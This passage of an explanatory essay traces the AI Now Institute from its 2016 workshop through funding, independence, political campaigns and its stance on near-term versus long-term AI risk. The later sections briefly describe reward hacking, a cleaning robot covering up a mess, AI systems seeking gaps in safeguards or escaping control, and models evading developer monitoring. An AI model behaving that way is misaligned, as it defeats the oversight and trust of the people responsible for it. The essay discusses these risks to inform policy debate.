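Researchers have had less success with copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking digital locks. In October 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office accepted that this research could be important, but concluded that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and their control over accounts, which Congress or other agencies might be better placed to address. This conclusion gave researchers some comfort because it implied that much AI testing does not involve breaking a digital lock. But they did not get the explicit protection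 that Crawford and Whittaker had wanted, and the next round of exemptions is not due until 2027.

### Codes of ethics

Crawford and Whittaker named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, among the bodies that should revise their codes of ethics. ACM replaced its 1992 code in June 2018. The new code calls for members to take "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning, act against discrimination, and take special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure.

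This is close to the recommendation. But ACM published a first draft of the code in December 2016, less than three months after the AI Now 2016 Report, so the work had probably begun before the report. The code does not mention the event.

The new wording may not have changed much in practice. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. They showed some participants the ACM code first, and found no significant difference between their answers and those of the others. ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but a programmer, unlike a doctor, can work without belonging to a professional body or holding a license.

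Ethics teaching now has a firmer place in the computer science curriculum. In 2024, ACM and two other professional societies published new guidelines for computer science degrees that treat ethics and social effects as part of each technical subject. Universities decide whether to follow them. Crawford and Whittaker had proposed requiring computer science students to study civil rights and civil liberties, but the United States still has no general requirement of this kind.

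## How the workshop became the AI Now Institute

Crawford and Whittaker held a second symposium on July 10, 2017, at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Wright (2017) announced the date for the Computing Community Consortium in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*. Some accounts place the symposium in November, the month the institute launched, but the organizers had already thanked the experts who took part in it in their new report that October.

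The organizers used the same format as in New York, and more than 100 experts took part, according to the AI Now Institute's *2017 Symposium*. The White House was not a host this time. The Media Lab, the MacArthur Foundation and the philanthropic Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund funded the event. One panel, "Governance Gaps Under Trump," discussed how the change of president had affected AI policy. The organizers also looked less far ahead than before. Microsoft's *AINow Symposium Recap* (2017) reported that they asked each guest which issue most needed attention within the next 12 months.

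On the day of the symposium, Data & Society (2017) named AI Now as one of nine organizations that the Ethics and Governance fund was supporting. In October the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post at the institute to guide research on AI and civil rights. On October 18 the AI Now Institute (2017) published its second annual report, with MacArthur's support, and said it would officially launch in November.

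NYU celebrated the launch on November 15. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools backed the institute, including engineering, business and law. Nicole Wong, who had spoken at the 2016 public symposium, joined its advisory board. The institute also partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union. Crawford and Whittaker kept their jobs at Microsoft and Google.

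The AI Now Institute took its name, founders, mix of disciplines, and yearly symposium and report from the 2016 workshop. Foundations and NYU turned the workshop into an organization. The founders added a permanent research staff, which enabled the institute to take positions, and they presented the 2017 recommendations as the institute's own views.

NYU called the institute the first of its kind and the first AI research institute founded and led by women. A year later, in *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) called it the first university research center "focused specifically on AI's social significance" and one of only a few led by women. The claim to be first depends on the word "specifically", because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened at the University of Cambridge in October 2016, also studied AI's effects on society, but alongside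 more distant questions.

### Stronger demands

In 2016 Crawford and Whittaker asked for research into fairness. A year later, in *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), they and their co-authors wrote that public agencies responsible for matters such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should no longer use "black box" AI.

A "black box" usually means a system whose workings nobody can follow. Campolo and colleagues also applied the term to software that nobody had reviewed or validated, even if a public agency had written it. At a minimum, they wanted such systems to be open to public auditing and testing. Whittaker described the proposed ban as temporary, to last "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness."

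One of the AI Now Institute's examples was a 1990s program at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that missed a major risk factor in pneumonia patients. It learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were accurate, but these patients survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the program might have sent them home. The researchers noticed the error because they could read this program's rules. A more accurate neural network had probably learned the same thing in a form nobody could read.

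An agency that gives up its software must go back to human judgment, which can also be hard to inspect. The National Science and Technology Council had pointed out that people may be unable to explain why a decision "felt right," whereas a trained program's procedure is fully known, though it may be too long to interpret. Outsiders can at least test the program. That is a good argument for the audits Campolo and colleagues wanted, but a weaker one for banning every system that is hard to interpret.

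By 2018 the institute wanted regulation, and Whittaker and colleagues recommended giving more power to the agencies that already oversee particular fields, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. They argued that health, education and criminal justice each had their own history, rules and hazards, and that a national AI safety body would lack the necessary expertise. This approach works well for a program with one purpose, such as assessing pneumonia patients, but less well for today's language models, which a company may sell to hospitals, schools and employers. Each agency could check how people used the model in its own field, but none would be responsible for the model itself.

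The institute also became more skeptical of codes of ethics. In 2016 its founders asked professional societies to revise them, and in 2017 Campolo and colleagues called for strong oversight to accompany them. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues wrote that such commitments had little measurable effect on software development unless companies tied them to accountability.

They also warned against relying on mathematical definitions of fairness. They gave the example of US immigration authorities, who had altered their risk assessment software so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. Such a program treats all groups identically, so it would pass a test that only compared how often it recommended detention for each group.

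### Independence and corporate money

Whittaker helped organize employee protests at Google in 2018. In April 2019 she told colleagues that the company had said she would have to give up her work at AI Now to stay. Google denied retaliating against her. She left that July. Since 2022 she has been president of Signal, the nonprofit behind the messaging app. The AI Now Institute lists her as its chief advisor, but Crawford is no longer on its team. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run it.

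In November 2021 Whittaker, Kak and West became advisers to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Whittaker and colleagues had urged consumer protection agencies in 2018 to apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products, and the appointment let them press for this from inside. Their influence on the commission is hard to judge. Its most striking AI remedy, forcing companies to delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, predates their arrival.

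The institute became independent in mid-2022 and now refuses corporate donations, including from the technology companies it studies. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, the institute's earlier funders included Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind.

The change of policy does not show that corporate money had distorted the earlier work. Crawford and Whittaker were working for Microsoft and Google when they called for an end to black box systems. In 2018, still employed there, they and their colleagues criticized Google's work on a military drone program and asked AI companies to waive trade secrecy for software they sold to governments.

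But an employer or donor can also influence research by deciding whom to keep supporting. If Whittaker's account is right, Google tried to make her choose between her job and the institute. That happened almost three years after the workshop, so it is weak evidence about the 2016 agenda. It is still a good reason for the institute to avoid depending on such companies again.

Foundation money can also come with ties to the technology industry or with views about AI. In June 2024 the institute's supporters included the Omidyar Network, whose founder made his fortune from eBay, and the Mozilla Foundation, whose Firefox business earns most of its revenue from Google. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the institute's work on national security, as part of an initiative meant to persuade people that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is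 not inevitable," a view the institute already held. The institute says that funders do not dictate its research or findings.

### From expert workshop to public campaign

The institute's recent work is openly political. In *Artificial Power*, its *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report*, the institute's staff urged the public to resist the technology industry's plans for AI. In a passage quoted by Fortune, they wrote that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us." They argued that the industry's plans devalued people's skills and made systems harder for the people they affected to understand, whether or not the technology worked. They also claimed that it often didn't work, which has become harder to defend as AI has improved. The improvement doesn't weaken their argument about power, because a company gains more control from a system that works.

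On October 19, 2026, the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, held the People's AI Assembly in New York. The institute's summaries of press coverage describe a crowd that spilled onto the balconies to hear speakers including Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission when the institute's staff advised it. Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor, supported a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers. Ten years after officials came to AI Now 2016 to listen to invited specialists, the institute was helping to build public pressure on them.

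The institute also still works through official channels. In June 2026, according to the AI Now Institute, West testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and Katie Wells, a senior fellow, testified before a House subcommittee on worker protections. Wells has also studied the use of AI in healthcare work for the report "Uber for Nursing," which extends the founders' 2016 concern about software that manages workers to healthcare.

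### Near-term and long-term risk

In the AI Now 2016 Report, Crawford and Whittaker argued that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Crawford made the same point in a New York Times article that June. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, quoted her description of superintelligence as "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (Baum 2016).

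There was a strong case in 2016 for focusing on AI's near-term effects. Investigators could identify the people whom faulty software had harmed, and lawmakers could respond. Nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, so it was hard to say what would make one safe. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared the fear of superintelligence to seeing better car engines and concluding that warp drives were "just around the corner."

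Kak added a political argument in a 2023 article that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. She said that technology leaders who wrote public letters about AI risk were deciding "who counts as an expert in this conversation." This is a fair complaint about who gets heard, but it doesn't affect whether the leaders' warnings are true.

The case for working on long-term risk rests on the size of the possible harm and the time needed to prevent it. People can correct an unfair hiring program after it fails, but they may not get a second chance with a machine that escapes their control. In 2016 Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of highly capable AI, made this case to the White House in response to its request for comment. He argued that machine learning had advanced because researchers built things to see what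 happened, but that they should not develop superintelligent machines that way. He said they needed to search in advance for ways their safeguards could fail, as security engineers do, because a capable system might find a way around them.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces Critch's answer and others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested research that could start immediately, including work on "reward hacking," in which a program meets its stated goal by an unwanted shortcut. Alex Kozak of X, a research company with the same parent as Google, gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it.

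The National Science and Technology Council mostly sided with Crawford and Whittaker on priorities. It wrote that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy," because the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety. But it also recommended investing in research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and MIRI called the result "very promising."

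Baum also thought the two concerns were compatible. He wanted AI researchers to care more about benefiting society than about capability, which would help with both. Research on unwanted side effects might keep a military drone from killing civilians now and a superintelligent stock trader from harming people later. Governments that understood AI better could also make better policy on either problem.

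This argument is persuasive for research and expertise, but the two sides can still want different institutions. In 2018 the AI Now Institute's staff opposed a national AI safety body. Someone who feared losing control of a single very capable model would have good reason to want such a body, since no regulator of hospitals or schools would oversee the model as a whole.

In 2026, the AI Now Institute holds that AI safety matters but that claims about human extinction lack evidence. In press comments summarized by the institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended established risk assessment methods. Her colleague Boyan Milanov, commenting on "rogue" behavior by AI systems, blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice.

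Their approach has the advantage of giving companies duties that a regulator could enforce. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had proposed something similar in 2016, when he told the White House that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. The difficulty, which Critch's argument points to, is that a capable AI system, unlike a worn brake, might look for gaps in its safeguards. Cybersecurity does plan for intelligent opponents, so Milanov's remedy answers Critch better than ordinary safety engineering does, but its defenses may not hold against a system that is better at finding weaknesses than the people who designed them.

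### The 20-year forecast

The National Science and Technology Council wrote in October 2016 that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. It saw a wide gap between programs that did one thing well and general AI, and decades of attempts had done little to close it. As an example of past overconfidence, it cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years to come true.

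The council's own evidence was less one-sided. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, only four years after the council's forecast ends. It acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

Halfway through the period, the forecast looks far too confident. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Models still fall short of general AI because they are unreliable and make mistakes about images that few people would make. So the forecast could still come true, but few people would now call the opposite outcome very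 unlikely.

MIRI quoted some signs that general AI might be approaching, which researchers had suggested to the council in 2016. One was a single method that could replace many specialized ones. Another was progress in transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned to new kinds of task. Both have largely happened. One language model can now write, program, interpret images and do mathematics, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. A third sign was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person, which robots cannot yet do.

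Faster progress weakens the council's claim that the government should do almost the same things whether or not AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, though it does not show that one is likely. Checking before release whether a model can evade its developer's monitoring makes sense for agents that can work unsupervised for a day, but it would have made little sense for the software of 2016. An agency that dealt only with existing hiring or credit software would have had no reason to prepare for such checks.
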